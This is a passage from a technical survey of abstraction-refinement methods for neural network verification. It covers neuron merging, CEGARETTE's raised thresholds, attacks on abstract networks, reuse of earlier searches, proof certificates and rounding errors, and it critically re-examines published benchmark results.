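Besides look-ahead, Chau and colleagues propose two rules for choosing which neuron to restore. One picks the neuron whose value at the counterexample differs most from its replacement. The other also uses the network's gradient to account for how the network would have to change to correct its output. They found that removing many neurons and then restoring some gave better accuracy on test images than removing fewer to begin with, probably because the tool can evaluate each replacement alongside all the others. It's unclear whether this would also lead to more proofs.

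They count an input as a counterexample if A and N give it different labels, but note that any input that violates the specification could serve. Neither definition covers every failure when verification uses an error bound e, because the tool must then prove A(x) ≤ c − e, and this can fail even at an input where both networks satisfy the property and give the same output.

Take the network (17/7)·v1 + (8/7)·v2 and the property y ≤ 7.2, which holds. The two outputs differ by at most 10/21, or about 0.48, so the tool tries to prove that A never exceeds 6.72. The proof fails at (1, 0), where A and N both return 7. Replacing v3 causes no error at this input, so a rule that looks only at values there finds nothing to restore. The error bound comes from a different input, (1, 2/3). The tool therefore has to choose neurons by how much they add to e, or calculate a tighter e. (This particular network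 never falls below the original, so a tool that knew this could drop e altogether and prove the property.)

### When there is no input to test

Some verifiers return only a set of possible outputs. If the set contains a bad output, the proof has failed, but there may be no input x to run through N. This is usual with Ladner and Althoff's buckets, which replace neurons with ranges and track the rest as zonotopes. The tool can then refine only by reducing the tolerance δ, so that fewer neurons fit into a bucket, or equivalently by raising the fraction of neurons to keep.

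Take again the property that v2 − v3 never exceeds 3.5 on the unit square, where the true maximum is 10/3. With buckets centred at 0, reducing δ has the following effect:

| δ | Neurons deleted | Upper bound on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | v2 and v3 | 4 | fails |
| 2 | v3 | 4 | fails |
| 1 | none | 10/3, if the verifier is exact | proof |

The first refinement restores v2 but leaves the bound at 4. Restoring v3 instead would do the same, because the proof must account for how the two neurons vary together. The failed proof doesn't show this. One could test the input where v2 is largest, (1, 0), but the original network's output there is only 2.

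Whether a failed proof comes with an input depends on the verifier as well as the abstraction. For example, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's abstract network also returns sets, but their mixed-integer program treats the inputs as variables, so a solution includes an x that a tool can test on N.

Without such an input, a false property is especially hard to handle. Refinement can't lead to a proof, and if the verifier is incomplete, the loop may restore every neuron and still return "unknown". Running an attack on the original network alongside the loop may find a real counterexample.

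*Explaining, Fast and Slow* applies refinement without counterexamples to a task where partial results are useful. It looks for a small set of input features, such as pixels, whose values guarantee the network's label even when all other features vary within a given radius. The search begins with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If a proof succeeds on the reduced network, the feature can vary in the original too. A failed proof is inconclusive, so the feature stays fixed for now and the method tries again on a somewhat larger network. Freed features stay free, so the method has fewer left to check on each larger network.

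## Reducing the number and cost of refinement rounds

A coarse abstract network can fail many verification queries before one succeeds. Three additions to the 2020 loop are meant to reduce this work. The first changes the threshold in the query on A, the second runs an attack on A before calling the verifier, and the third reuses parts of earlier searches.

### Raising the threshold

CEGARETTE, the method in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, makes the query on A easier to prove by using a lower bound d on how much A exceeds N across P. If a verifier shows that A never exceeds c + d on P, then N(x) ≤ A(x) − d ≤ c for every x in P, so the property holds for N.

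In the paper's example, discussed earlier, N returns 34·x and A returns 70·x for x between 20 and 21, and the threshold is 800. Bound propagation shows that N is at most 714 and A is at least 1,400, so A exceeds N by at least 686. The tool raises the threshold for A to 800 + 686 = 1,486. Since A never exceeds 1,470, the first query proves the property.

In general, the tool computes a lower bound l_A on A's output and an upper bound u_N on N's output, and sets

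d = max(0, l_A − u_N)

It recalculates d after every refinement. The loop still ends because, once A computes the same function as N, l_A cannot be larger than u_N, so d is 0 and the query is the original one.

### What this rule can prove

The rule has a weakness that the paper doesn't mention. Suppose d > 0 and the verifier proves the new query. Then for any x in P,

l_A ≤ A(x) ≤ c + d = c + l_A − u_N

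Subtracting l_A from both ends gives u_N ≤ c. u_N is an upper bound on N's output, so bound propagation on the original network had proved the property before the verifier started. In the example, u_N is 714, which is below 800.

If u_N > c and d > 0, the new threshold c + d is below l_A, so every input in P violates the query on A, as it did with the lower threshold c. If d = 0, the two queries are identical. Raising the threshold therefore turns a failed query into a proof only when u_N ≤ c, which would have been enough to prove the property without the query.

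It can even miss such a proof, as the paper's example shows with other thresholds:

| c | Threshold for A | Inputs where A exceeds it | Does u_N = 714 prove the property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,486 | none | yes |
| 780 | 1,466 | x above about 20.94 | yes |
| 700 | 1,386 | all | no (the property is false) |

For c = 780, the tool would go on to refine A, although it had already computed a bound that settles the question.

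### Reading the reported gain

The CEGARETTE experiments used robustness queries, with a time limit of two hours per query for ACAS Xu and three days per query for MNIST. Both tools used Marabou as the verifier.

| Networks | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Finished, 2020 tool | Finished, CEGARETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 6 | 300 | 397 | 851 |
| MNIST 1 | 5 | 144 | 396 | 576 |
| MNIST 2 | 6 | 320 | 230 | 718 |
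| MNIST 3 | 15 | 224 | 595 | 529 |
| Total | | | 1,618 | 2,674 |

CEGARETTE finished 65% more queries overall, but fewer on the third MNIST network. The paper attributes results like this to solvers' running time, which can change a lot after a small change to the query. The network's 15 layers may also matter, because bounds usually become looser with every layer.

The number of ACAS Xu queries that CEGARETTE finished depended heavily on the bounding method. It finished 397 with plain intervals, the same number as the 2020 tool. It finished 851 with symbolic bounds and 833 with DeepPoly, which is tighter but slower.

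These comparisons don't show how much the raised threshold helps, because the 2020 tool doesn't compute bounds on N first. A fairer baseline would compute u_N with the same symbolic method and stop if u_N ≤ c. If CEGARETTE works as published, the raised threshold could not add any proofs to this baseline. Among the MNIST queries that both tools solved, CEGARETTE needed fewer refinements on 467 and the 2020 tool on 7. The missing check could explain much of CEGARETTE's gain on MNIST. The experimenters discarded every query for which any of 10,000 random samples was misclassified, and some of the remaining queries allowed each pixel to change by only 0.001, so bounds alone may have proved many of the remaining queries.

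The ACAS Xu result is harder to explain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CLEVEREST*, ran 900 robustness queries from the 2020 work and found that almost all of the properties are false. CEGARETTE's ACAS Xu queries come from the same source. If a property is false, u_N must be larger than c, so raising the threshold can affect only which counterexample the verifier returns. Of the ACAS Xu queries that both tools solved, the 2020 tool was faster on 272 and CEGARETTE on 115.

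The baseline may have run unusually slowly. In the residual reasoning experiments, the 2020 tool timed out on 116 of 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries, compared with 501 here. Both experiments used a two-hour limit, the same processor model and apparently the same queries. CEGARETTE's 49 timeouts are still fewer than 116, but measured against that figure, the improvement would be much smaller than the one in the table.

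### Bounding the difference itself

The rule for d compares the lowest possible output of A with the highest possible output of N, even if these occur at different inputs. A bound on A(x) − N(x) at the same input can be tighter. In the paper's example, the difference is 36·x, which is at least 720, so the threshold could rise to 1,520 instead of 1,486.

Unlike the published rule, such a bound can lead to new proofs. Change the output of the running example to v1 + v2 − v3, and let x1 lie between 0.9 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.1. The output is then 3·x1, so it never exceeds 3. Suppose the property is that it never exceeds 3.45. Plain intervals give u_N = 1 + 4 − 1.5 = 3.5, which is slightly too high. Merging v1 with v2 gives an abstract network with a maximum of 6.1, and the two methods continue as follows:

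- Intervals give l_A = 5, so the published rule sets d = 1.5 and the threshold to 4.95. Every input violates this query.
- The difference A(x) − N(x) equals v2 − v1, or 3·x1 + x2, which is at least 2.7. The threshold rises to 6.15, and the verifier proves the property.

(All three neurons are active throughout this region, so a symbolic method would find the maximum of 3 immediately. In deeper networks, symbolic bounds are loose too.)

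Methods for comparing two networks already compute such bounds. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) pairs the neurons of two networks and bounds the difference within each pair, layer by layer. A small example in the paper compares a network with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Subtracting the two networks' separately computed output ranges bounds the difference between −25.76 and 22.93, while working pair by pair narrows this to between −0.53 and 6.81.

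The method needs two networks of the same shape. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that adding zero rows to the narrower layer removes this restriction on width. A more natural approach for merged neurons is to replace each one with several copies that have the same incoming weights, one for each original neuron, and divide the merged neuron's outgoing weight among them. Each copy can then be compared with its original neuron.

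It's uncertain how tight the result would be. According to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), these methods give tighter bounds when the two networks have similar weights, but merging can change weights a lot. Computing the bound also requires analysing every neuron of N.

No constant d helps with the fully merged running example on the whole unit square, since its excess falls to zero at (0, 1), but a linear function of the input does. The excess is never below 5·x1 − 1.25·x2 on the square, so

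y ≤ 3·ReLU(4·x1 − x2) − 5·x1 + 1.25·x2

The right-hand side has only one ReLU, and its maximum is 7, the true maximum of y. Pairwise methods such as *ReluDiff* use linear functions of this kind internally. The function has to bound the difference directly, because subtracting separate linear bounds on A and N would bring back the earlier problem.

### Attacking the abstract network first

The 2020 loop uses a complete verifier to find every counterexample, even on a network so coarse that almost any input would do. Zhao and colleagues add a cheaper step before it:

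1. Run a gradient attack on A. If it finds an input with A(x) > c, compute N(x).
2. If N(x) > c, report x as a real counterexample. Otherwise, refine A and attack again.
3. If the attack finds nothing, call the verifier and continue as in the 2020 loop.

An attack cannot prove a property, so every UNSAT verdict still comes from the verifier. A weak attack wastes some time but doesn't affect soundness.

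In the running example with y ≤ 10, the attack can find the spurious counterexample (1, 0) on the fully merged network. After the tool splits off v1, the next attack finds nothing, and one verifier call proves the property, compared with two in the 2020 loop.

Zhao and colleagues also use attacks to decide when to stop merging. Their tool first attacks N and stores every point the attack tries. After each merge, it runs the new network on these points and then attacks that network. If it finds a violation, it stops merging and, unlike the 2020 algorithm, discards the last merge.

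They tested both changes on 90 ACAS Xu safety queries, all UNSAT, with a three-hour limit per query. Every attack took 10 steps from each of 10 random starts.

| Merging | Attack in the loop | Solved, of 90 | Verifier calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | no | 41 | 2.24 |
| Full | yes | 61 | 1.09 |
| Attack-guided | no | 55 | 2.49 |
| Attack-guided | yes | 62 | 1.00 |

A proof needs at least one call, so with both changes the tool made no unnecessary calls. The attacks took an average of 0.26 seconds per query, while the 2020 tool spent 1,006.94 seconds verifying abstract networks. On queries that both tools solved, the average total time fell less sharply, from 3,584 to 2,076 seconds, because the final proof still takes most of the time.

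The first row does not count 28 other queries as solved, because Marabou reported UNSAT for an abstract network that had a counterexample. Zhao and colleagues confirmed these errors with a second complete verifier. The final verdicts were correct, since the properties are true of the original networks, but the proofs were invalid. Some of the developers of Marabou and the 2020 tool confirmed the problem and said that it occurs in networks with both very small and very large weights. Full merging tends to produce such networks because it adds up the outgoing weights of large groups of neurons.

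Adding attacks to the loop eliminated the errors, because the attack found a counterexample before Marabou could miss it. Some of the increase from 41 to 61 comes from avoiding solver errors, not from saving time. The same errors could have made full merging look faster in the 2020 experiments, since a false UNSAT ends the loop early.

On the 900 robustness queries, the tool with attacks in the loop solved 877 and the one without solved 860. Both used attack-guided merging. The average speed-up was 29.52, but this figure exaggerates the value of attacking abstract networks. Almost all of these properties are false, and attack-guided merging begins by attacking N. If this attack succeeds, the algorithm as printed discards the counterexample and returns N unmerged. The tool without attacks in the loop then uses Marabou to find a counterexample again. Reporting the first counterexample would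 probably have removed most of the difference between the tools.

The false properties, as well as large margins, may explain why very small abstract networks were enough to settle most of these queries in 2020. Most verdicts were probably counterexamples, and a coarse network can lead the verifier to a real counterexample by luck, especially if N has many.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the largest input change at which a network stays robust. This takes a series of queries, each narrowing the range of possible answers. In six hours, their tool completed an average of 3.35 steps per search, compared with 1.2 without attacks in the loop.

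### Keeping what earlier rounds learned

When a query needs the verifier, the verifier may repeat much of the previous round's search through branches with fixed ReLU states. In residual reasoning, Elboher and colleagues record which branches contained no violation on the abstract network A and use this record to skip branches after refinement.

In the running example with y ≤ 7.5, merging v1 and v3 gives the neuron u = ReLU(2·x1 − 2·x2) and an abstract network whose maximum output is 8. Suppose the verifier first tries the branch where v2 is inactive and u is active. Only the point (0, 0) lies in this branch, and the output there is 0, so the branch contains no violation. The verifier then finds the spurious counterexample (1, 0), and the tool splits u back into v1 and v3. In the next query, the verifier can skip the branch where v2 is inactive and v1 and v3 are both active.

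To see why this is sound, suppose that the refined network A′ had a violation x in the skipped branch:

1. The layers before u are the same in both networks, so the merge rule makes u's weighted sum at least as large as those of v1 and v3. Since they are active at x, u is active too.
2. Refinement never raises the output here, so A(x) ≥ A′(x) > 7.5.
3. So x would also violate the property on A, in a branch where the verifier has already shown that there is no violation.

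In the second step, the tool must undo merges in reverse order, because other orders can raise the output. The same argument works for dec neurons with active and inactive swapped.

The first step proves more than Elboher and colleagues use. If either v1 or v3 is active, u must be active. Their rule skips only the case where both are active, but the verifier could skip all three cases where at least one is. In the example, v1 and v3 must both be inactive whenever v2 is, apart from the harmless point (0, 0). With the stronger rule, the verifier would not need to split further on v1 or v3 in that part of the search.

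If a recorded branch fixes other neurons too, the verifier must check that the same argument applies to them:

- Neurons in earlier layers, and other neurons in the same layer, must have the same states in both searches.
- In later layers, inc neurons must be active and dec neurons inactive.

The second condition is necessary because merging raises later inc neurons and lowers later dec neurons. An inc neuron that is active in A′ is therefore also active in A, but one that is inactive in A′ may be active in A. In that case, x would belong to a different branch of the earlier search. Elboher and colleagues require every neuron in the later layers to meet this condition, though it is needed only for the neurons that the recorded branch fixed.

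CEGARETTE and the attacks work with any suitable verifier, but residual reasoning requires changes inside the verifier. Elboher and colleagues therefore modified Marabou and compared the modified version with the 2020 tool on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, each limited to two hours.

| | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts, 900 robustness queries | 116 | 95 |
| Timeouts, 180 safety queries | 9 | 7 |
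| Solved by this version only | 5 | 28 |
| Faster by more than 5 seconds | 119 | 188 |
| Average search states visited | 7.178 | 5.634 |

The search became 21.5% smaller, but recording and checking branches took an average of 82 of the 885 seconds per query. Each query had only about seven states, so there was little to skip. Harder queries with larger searches might benefit more if enough branches meet the conditions.

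Reuse is simpler if the network stays the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) keeps infeasible combinations of ReLU states from one query to the next. These remain valid whenever the new query has a smaller input region or a smaller set of bad outputs, with no conditions on later layers. Keeping them cut the average time to search for the largest robust input change on an MNIST network from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the average time for verification that splits difficult input regions into smaller ones from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The technique should also work on an abstract network that a tool reuses for smaller regions.

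Combining residual reasoning with CEGARETTE is less straightforward, because CEGARETTE's threshold can fall from c + d to c + d′ after a refinement. The soundness argument for residual reasoning then requires every violation on the refined network A′ at the lower threshold to be a violation on A at the higher one. This can fail for an input where the threshold falls by more than the output does between A and A′, so the tool could skip a branch that contains a violation.

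Attacks and residual reasoning can be combined safely, but their savings overlap. On the safety queries, attacks reduced verifier calls to one per query, so residual reasoning would have no earlier search to reuse. It would help mainly where attacks miss the counterexamples and the verifier still has to run several times.

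## Checking that a proof on the small network holds for the original

The theorems about merging and freezing apply only to a network A built exactly according to the rules, so they don't cover a program that drops an edge or uses the wrong range. Mistakes that make A's output too low are the dangerous ones, because the refinement loop tests counterexamples but not proofs.

### The claims behind an UNSAT verdict

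To get from "UNSAT on A" to "the property holds for N", five claims must be true:

| Claim | How it can fail | How the failure can show |
|---|---|---|
| The query describes the intended property | A comparison points the wrong way, or the input region is too small | A known violation doesn't satisfy the query |
| The split network computes the same function as N | A copy of a neuron loses an edge | The outputs differ on ordinary inputs |
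| A over-approximates the split network | The tool merges neurons whose incoming values can be negative | A(x) < N(x) at some x in P |
| The ranges for frozen or deleted neurons hold on P | They come from samples or from a different region | A neuron leaves its range at some x in P |
| No input in P violates the property on A | The verifier has a bug or a rounding error | Somebody finds an x in P with A(x) > c |

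No proof can fully establish the first claim, because a correct proof of the wrong statement looks like any other proof. For example, the ACAS Xu networks give the advice with the lowest score, so a query written for the highest score would test a different property. File formats can cause similar mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of the competition's property format had no well-defined syntax, so tools differed slightly in what they accepted. The 2026 version has a formal grammar.

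The last claim fails surprisingly often. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, falsely reported some of these networks as robust. Both used the same library, which treated pooling windows as always moving by their own width. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. Merging can also make verifier errors more likely, as when Marabou gave 28 false UNSAT answers on fully merged networks.

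### Rounding errors

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but 32-bit floating-point numbers have only about seven significant digits. Suppose two inc neurons both output 1 and have outgoing weights of 1 and 0.00000001. In 32-bit arithmetic these weights add up to exactly 1, so A returns 1 while the exact output of N is 1.00000001.

A tool can prevent this by rounding up every weight and bias that leads into an inc neuron and rounding down every one that leads into a dec neuron. Since the incoming values are non-negative, this rounding can only raise the output. Taking a maximum or minimum needs no rounding, because it selects a number that is already stored.

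Rounding in the verifier and in the deployed network can still cause errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, developed a search for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the result of a floating-point calculation depends on its precision and on the order of the operations. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

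Rounding can even break the merge rule's assumption that the activation function never decreases. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), SoftSign meets this assumption in exact arithmetic, but its 32-bit version sometimes decreases. ReLU doesn't have this problem, because max(0, z) involves no rounding.

These rounding errors are usually tiny, so they matter mainly when the margin is also tiny. The 2026 competition accepts a counterexample without penalty if its output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, but such a counterexample doesn't overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases can depend on how the network is executed. A practitioner can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter threshold than necessary, but a guarantee would need a proven bound on the rounding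 error.

### What a proof certificate contains

A certificate is a record that lets a separate program, the checker, confirm a verdict without repeating the search. For SAT, the counterexample is enough. For UNSAT, the verifier has to record why no branch of its search contains a counterexample. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such records to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Their certificate is a tree in which each inner node is a case split on one ReLU and each leaf holds numbers that prove a contradiction.

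Take the earlier property that v2 − v3 never exceeds 3.5 on the unit square. A tree for it needs three leaves:

- v2 inactive: the output is −v3, which is at most 0.
- v2 active and v3 inactive: here 2·x1 − 3·x2 ≤ 0, and the output is 4·x1 − x2 = (10/3)·x1 + (1/3)·(2·x1 − 3·x2) ≤ 10/3.
- Both active: here 2·x1 − 3·x2 ≥ 0, and the output is 2·x1 + 2·x2 = (10/3)·x1 − (2/3)·(2·x1 − 3·x2) ≤ 10/3.

The certificate has to supply only the multipliers, such as 1/3 and 2/3. Finding them requires a linear programming solver, but checking them takes a few multiplications and additions. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints at a leaf contradict each other. For constraints written as M·z ≤ r, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* lists what the checker must confirm about the multipliers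 λ:

λ ≥ 0, λᵀM = 0 and λᵀr < 0

Any z that satisfied the constraints would then give 0 ≤ λᵀr < 0, which is impossible.

Rounding errors in the solver don't necessarily invalidate the proof. If the solver returns a multiplier of 0.333 instead of 1/3 for the second leaf, the checker can recompute the combination exactly and get an upper bound of 3.334, which is still below 3.5. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) exports the multipliers as exact fractions, so the proof can be checked without trusting the solver.

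Isac and colleagues tested their method on 113 ACAS Xu queries that Marabou had reported as UNSAT. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of these leaves. An independent solver with more reliable arithmetic then proved each of the 77 cases in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were still correct. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. That figure may not include the time lost by switching off several of Marabou's bounding techniques, which the method did not yet support.

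The checker must be trustworthy too, but it is much simpler than a verifier. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) says that verification tools have over 20,000 lines of code. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou includes its own checker, and that researchers have also checked Marabou's proofs with a separate program written in Imandra, a language that supports formal proofs about programs.

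### A proof in two parts

A certificate for A proves nothing about N. In the 2022 experiments, Marabou's preprocessing already fell outside the certificate because it ran before proof recording began, and a merging step would fall outside it in the same way. In their 2025 work on proof production, Elboher and colleagues close this gap by dividing the proof in two:

1. If the query on A is UNSAT, then the query on N is UNSAT.
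2. The query on A is UNSAT.

Together these imply that the query on N is UNSAT. An existing proof-producing verifier can supply the second part, so they contribute a method for the first. The checker must also confirm that both parts refer to the same A, the same region and the same property. Otherwise, a program that rounded the weights of A when exporting it could produce two valid proofs about different versions of A, and the conclusion about N would not follow.

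The algorithm can run the refinement loop with any verifier, including one that cannot produce proofs. It tries to generate the two parts of the proof only after an UNSAT answer, and it refines A again if either attempt fails. It therefore doesn't spend time recording proofs for coarse networks that fail, but it has to solve the final query twice.

They expect this to make proofs shorter, because the tree in the second part has fewer neurons to split on. The first part has no tree and requires reading the weights of N and recomputing some ranges, so it should grow roughly in proportion to the size of N.

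### Certificates for networks with interval biases

Elboher and colleagues work out the first part for CORA, the tool that implements Ladner and Althoff's buckets. Their proof starts with a copy of N in which every bias b becomes the interval [b, b]. It then goes through the layers in order, showing at each step that the new network's output set contains the previous one:

N(x) ∈ A_0(x) ⊆ A_1(x) ⊆ … ⊆ A(x)

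At each step, the checker confirms that the remaining weights are unchanged and that the new bias interval equals the deleted neurons' ranges multiplied by their outgoing weights. It needs only A and the original query as input, because it can rebuild the intermediate networks.

Marabou expects ordinary biases, so the second part needs a translation. In the running example, deleting v1 and v3 leaves v2 + [0, 3]. Elboher and colleagues offer two ways to write this:

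- as a pair of inequalities, v2 ≤ y ≤ v2 + 3
- as y = v2 + p, where p is an additional input between 0 and 3

The first adds inequalities and the second adds variables. In both cases y is at most 7, so Marabou can prove y ≤ 10 and record the proof as usual.

The 2025 paper contains a mistake that such a check should catch. In its example, the deleted neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, but the inequalities for Marabou use [−0.05, 0.45], which the paper gives as the range of the whole output. Under the paper's ranges for the remaining neurons, those neurons contribute at least −5·0.22 + 1.4 = 0.3. A verifier could therefore prove that the output never falls below 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, although the original network returns 0.2 at (1, 1, 1, 1). A checker that recomputed the interval and compared it with the inequalities would reject them.

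The rule for each layer, as printed, also doesn't require evidence that the neurons' ranges are correct. A checker should recompute them from P, which takes little work with plain intervals. Tighter ranges can break the step-by-step argument, as in the earlier example with r1 = ReLU(x), r2 = ReLU(1 − x) and s = ReLU(r1 + r2). After r1 and r2 are removed, s can be anything from 0 to 2 in the abstract network. A precise method would find that s is always 1 in N, and deleting s with this range would shrink the output set from [0, 2] to {1}. The result is still correct for N, but the new set no longer contains the previous one, so the proof would need to compare it with N directly.

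Elboher and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and report no implementation or measurements. None appears to have been published by late 2026. Related work has concentrated on the verifier's half of the proof. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), for example, made proofs 37% to 82% smaller in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. The organisers of the 2026 competition still describe mandatory UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal.

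### A simpler check for the max/min rule

The 2025 work doesn't cover inc and dec neurons, but a checker for them could be short. It would first confirm that the copies of each neuron have the original incoming weights and bias and share out its outgoing edges, that the signs of the weights match the labels, and that the values entering each merged layer are non-negative. For an edge from a group S to an inc group T in the next layer, it would then check

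weight in A ≥ Σ_{p in S} w(p,t) for every t in T

For a dec group, the weight must be at most each of these sums. Biases and frozen constants need similar comparisons, and the constants also need proven ranges. The checker doesn't need the order of the merges as input, because both orders described earlier satisfy these inequalities. For the fully merged running example, it would confirm that 4 is at least 1, 4 and 2, that −1 is at least −2, −1 and −3, and that the outgoing weight of 3 is at least 1 + 1 + 1.

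One could also prove a rule sound once instead of checking every run. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) does this for bounding rules, covering all networks up to a chosen size. Attempting such a proof for a merging rule should expose a missing condition, such as non-negativity, but it would not find a mistake in a separate program that implements the rule.

### Tests to run without a certificate

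Most tools produce no certificate for their merges, but a few tests take very little time:

- Run N and the split network on random inputs. The outputs should agree except for rounding.
- Run N and A on the same inputs and compare individual neurons. A merged inc neuron must be at least as large as each neuron it replaces, and a merged dec neuron at most as large. Every frozen or deleted neuron must stay within its range.
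- Check that A(x) ≥ N(x), or that the set A(x) contains N(x), at random inputs, at corners of P and at points from an attack on N. If P allows negative inputs, include many of them.
- Give the whole tool a property that is known to be false. In the running example, N(1, 0) = 7, so an UNSAT verdict for y ≤ 6.9 would reveal an error somewhere in the chain.

The competition entry ACT automates a check of this kind by comparing sampled runs with the bounds that its verifier computes.

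Comparing neurons can reveal errors that the output hides. Suppose a faulty program merges v1 and v3 by averaging their incoming weights instead of taking the maximum. The result is

2·ReLU(1.5·x1 − 2.5·x2) + v2

This network agrees with N at all four corners of the unit square, so testing the output there doesn't reveal the error. Comparing neuron values there does, because at (1, 0) the merged neuron is 1.5 and v3 is 2. The output is too low only where x2 lies between x1/2 and 2·x1/3, which is one twelfth of the square. At (1, 0.6), for instance, it is 3.4 instead of 3.6. Fifty random inputs have about a 99% chance of including a point in this region, though the chance can be far lower in high dimensions.

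A single failed test proves that something is wrong, but passed tests always leave infinitely many inputs unchecked. Checking only the corners of an input box is enough in special cases, such as finding the maximum of a convex function, which always occurs at a corner. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr et al., 2026) uses this fact. The running example is convex because it adds up ReLUs with positive weights, so its corner values of 0, 7, 0 and 3 prove that its maximum is 7. But the difference N(x) − A(x) is generally not convex, as the averaging error shows.

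The counterexamples planted in *SoundnessBench* show how much testing can miss. Zhou and colleagues kept only those that attacks with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each failed to find. In one network with 25 inputs that could each change by up to 0.5, the planted counterexamples were on average about 0.00026 away from an input with the right label. They were close to corners of the input region, but each coordinate could be up to 0.01 away from the corner, so even testing all 33.5 million corners might have missed them.

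## When the reduction saves time and when it does not

Reduction adds work before it saves any. A tool has to bound the neurons, split and merge them, and then call the verifier at least once. The detour saves time only if

time to build and refine A + time for all queries on A < time for one query on N

If a verifier settles the original query in a second, reducing the network can save almost no time. Published comparisons mostly support this, but their headline percentages can be misleading.

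### Early results against Marabou

In 2020, Elboher and colleagues compared Marabou alone with Marabou on fully merged networks. They used two sets of ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 20 hours per query.

| | 90 safety queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median seconds, Marabou alone | 63,671 | 15.07 |
| Median seconds, with merging | 1,045 | 0.026 |
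| Average size of the abstract networks that settled a query | 385 | 104.4 |

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved. The sizes include inputs and outputs, so the original networks have 310 neurons.

On the safety queries, merging cut the median runtime by a factor of about 61. These queries were hard for the version of Marabou available at the time, with a median runtime of almost 18 hours. Some of the 58 verdicts may rest on invalid proofs, though, since Zhao and colleagues later ran the tool on 90 such queries and found 28 false UNSAT answers.

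On the 900 robustness queries, merging cut the median solving time by a factor of about 580, but the merging tool solved 88 fewer queries than Marabou alone. The tool spent 1,900 hours on the 95 queries it failed to solve, and the median leaves these out. Marabou alone solved 88 of them. Somebody who needed all 900 verdicts would have been better off without merging.

The average size of 104.4 has the same bias, because a query that times out has usually gone through many refinements. If the networks for the 95 unsolved queries had ended with 1,000 neurons each, the average over all 900 would have been about 199.

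Combining the two versions would probably have beaten using either alone. The merging tool took a fraction of a second on at least half of the 805 queries, so one could run it for up to a minute on each query and switch to the original network if it hasn't finished. Over 900 queries, this would add at most 15 hours.

### Harder queries gain more

Liu and colleagues tested NARv on an MNIST classifier with two layers of 256 neurons and a CIFAR-10 classifier with six layers of 100. They ran it with Marabou and with Planet, another complete verifier, and allowed 10 hours per query. Each cell below gives the number of queries solved, out of 25 per row for MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, and the average time in seconds.

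| Network, pixel change | Marabou alone | NARv with Marabou | Planet alone | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | 25 / 60 | 25 / 100 | 25 / 366 | 25 / 119 |
| MNIST, 0.03 | 22 / 7,085 | 25 / 972 | 25 / 1,182 | 25 / 260 |
| MNIST, 0.04 | 15 / 17,063 | 25 / 2,458 | 25 / 1,143 | 25 / 454 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 7 / 28,465 | 20 / 8,057 | 25 / 1,276 | 25 / 586 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 12 / 8,824 | 12 / 1,582 | 1 / 34,642 | 8 / 12,682 |
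| CIFAR-10, 0.002 | 4 / 28,516 | 8 / 12,545 | 0 / 36,000 | 7 / 19,097 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.003 | 0 / 36,000 | 7 / 15,242 | 0 / 36,000 | 3 / 15,250 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.004 | 0 / 36,000 | 7 / 15,201 | 0 / 36,000 | 3 / 21,187 |

NARv increased the average time in only one comparison, with Marabou at the easiest MNIST setting, where it rose from 60.34 to 99.54 seconds. NARv saved time with Planet at the same setting, but Planet alone was six times slower there than Marabou alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NARv may not speed up very easy queries, and suggest trying a fast incomplete method first.

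The averages count each timeout as 10 hours, which hides how the times are distributed. In the last row, NARv with Marabou timed out on five of the 12 queries, and these timeouts account for 15,000 of the 15,201 seconds in the average. The seven solved queries took about 344 seconds each on average, while Marabou alone solved none of the 12 within 10 hours. NARv was therefore more than 100 times as fast on those seven but didn't help on the other five, so the reported saving of 57.8% mostly reflects how many queries it solved.

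Two of the Planet entries are inconsistent. If NARv solved only 3 of 12 CIFAR-10 queries and the other nine ran for 10 hours, the average time must be at least 27,000 seconds, but the table gives 15,250 and 21,187. Either some runs stopped early without a verdict or some of the figures are wrong.

These gains also depend on the choice of verifier. α,β-CROWN won the 2021 competition, although Liu and colleagues call Marabou the most efficient of the 13 tools that competed. They didn't test NARv with α,β-CROWN or any other verifier based mainly on bound propagation.

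### Faster verifiers leave less to gain

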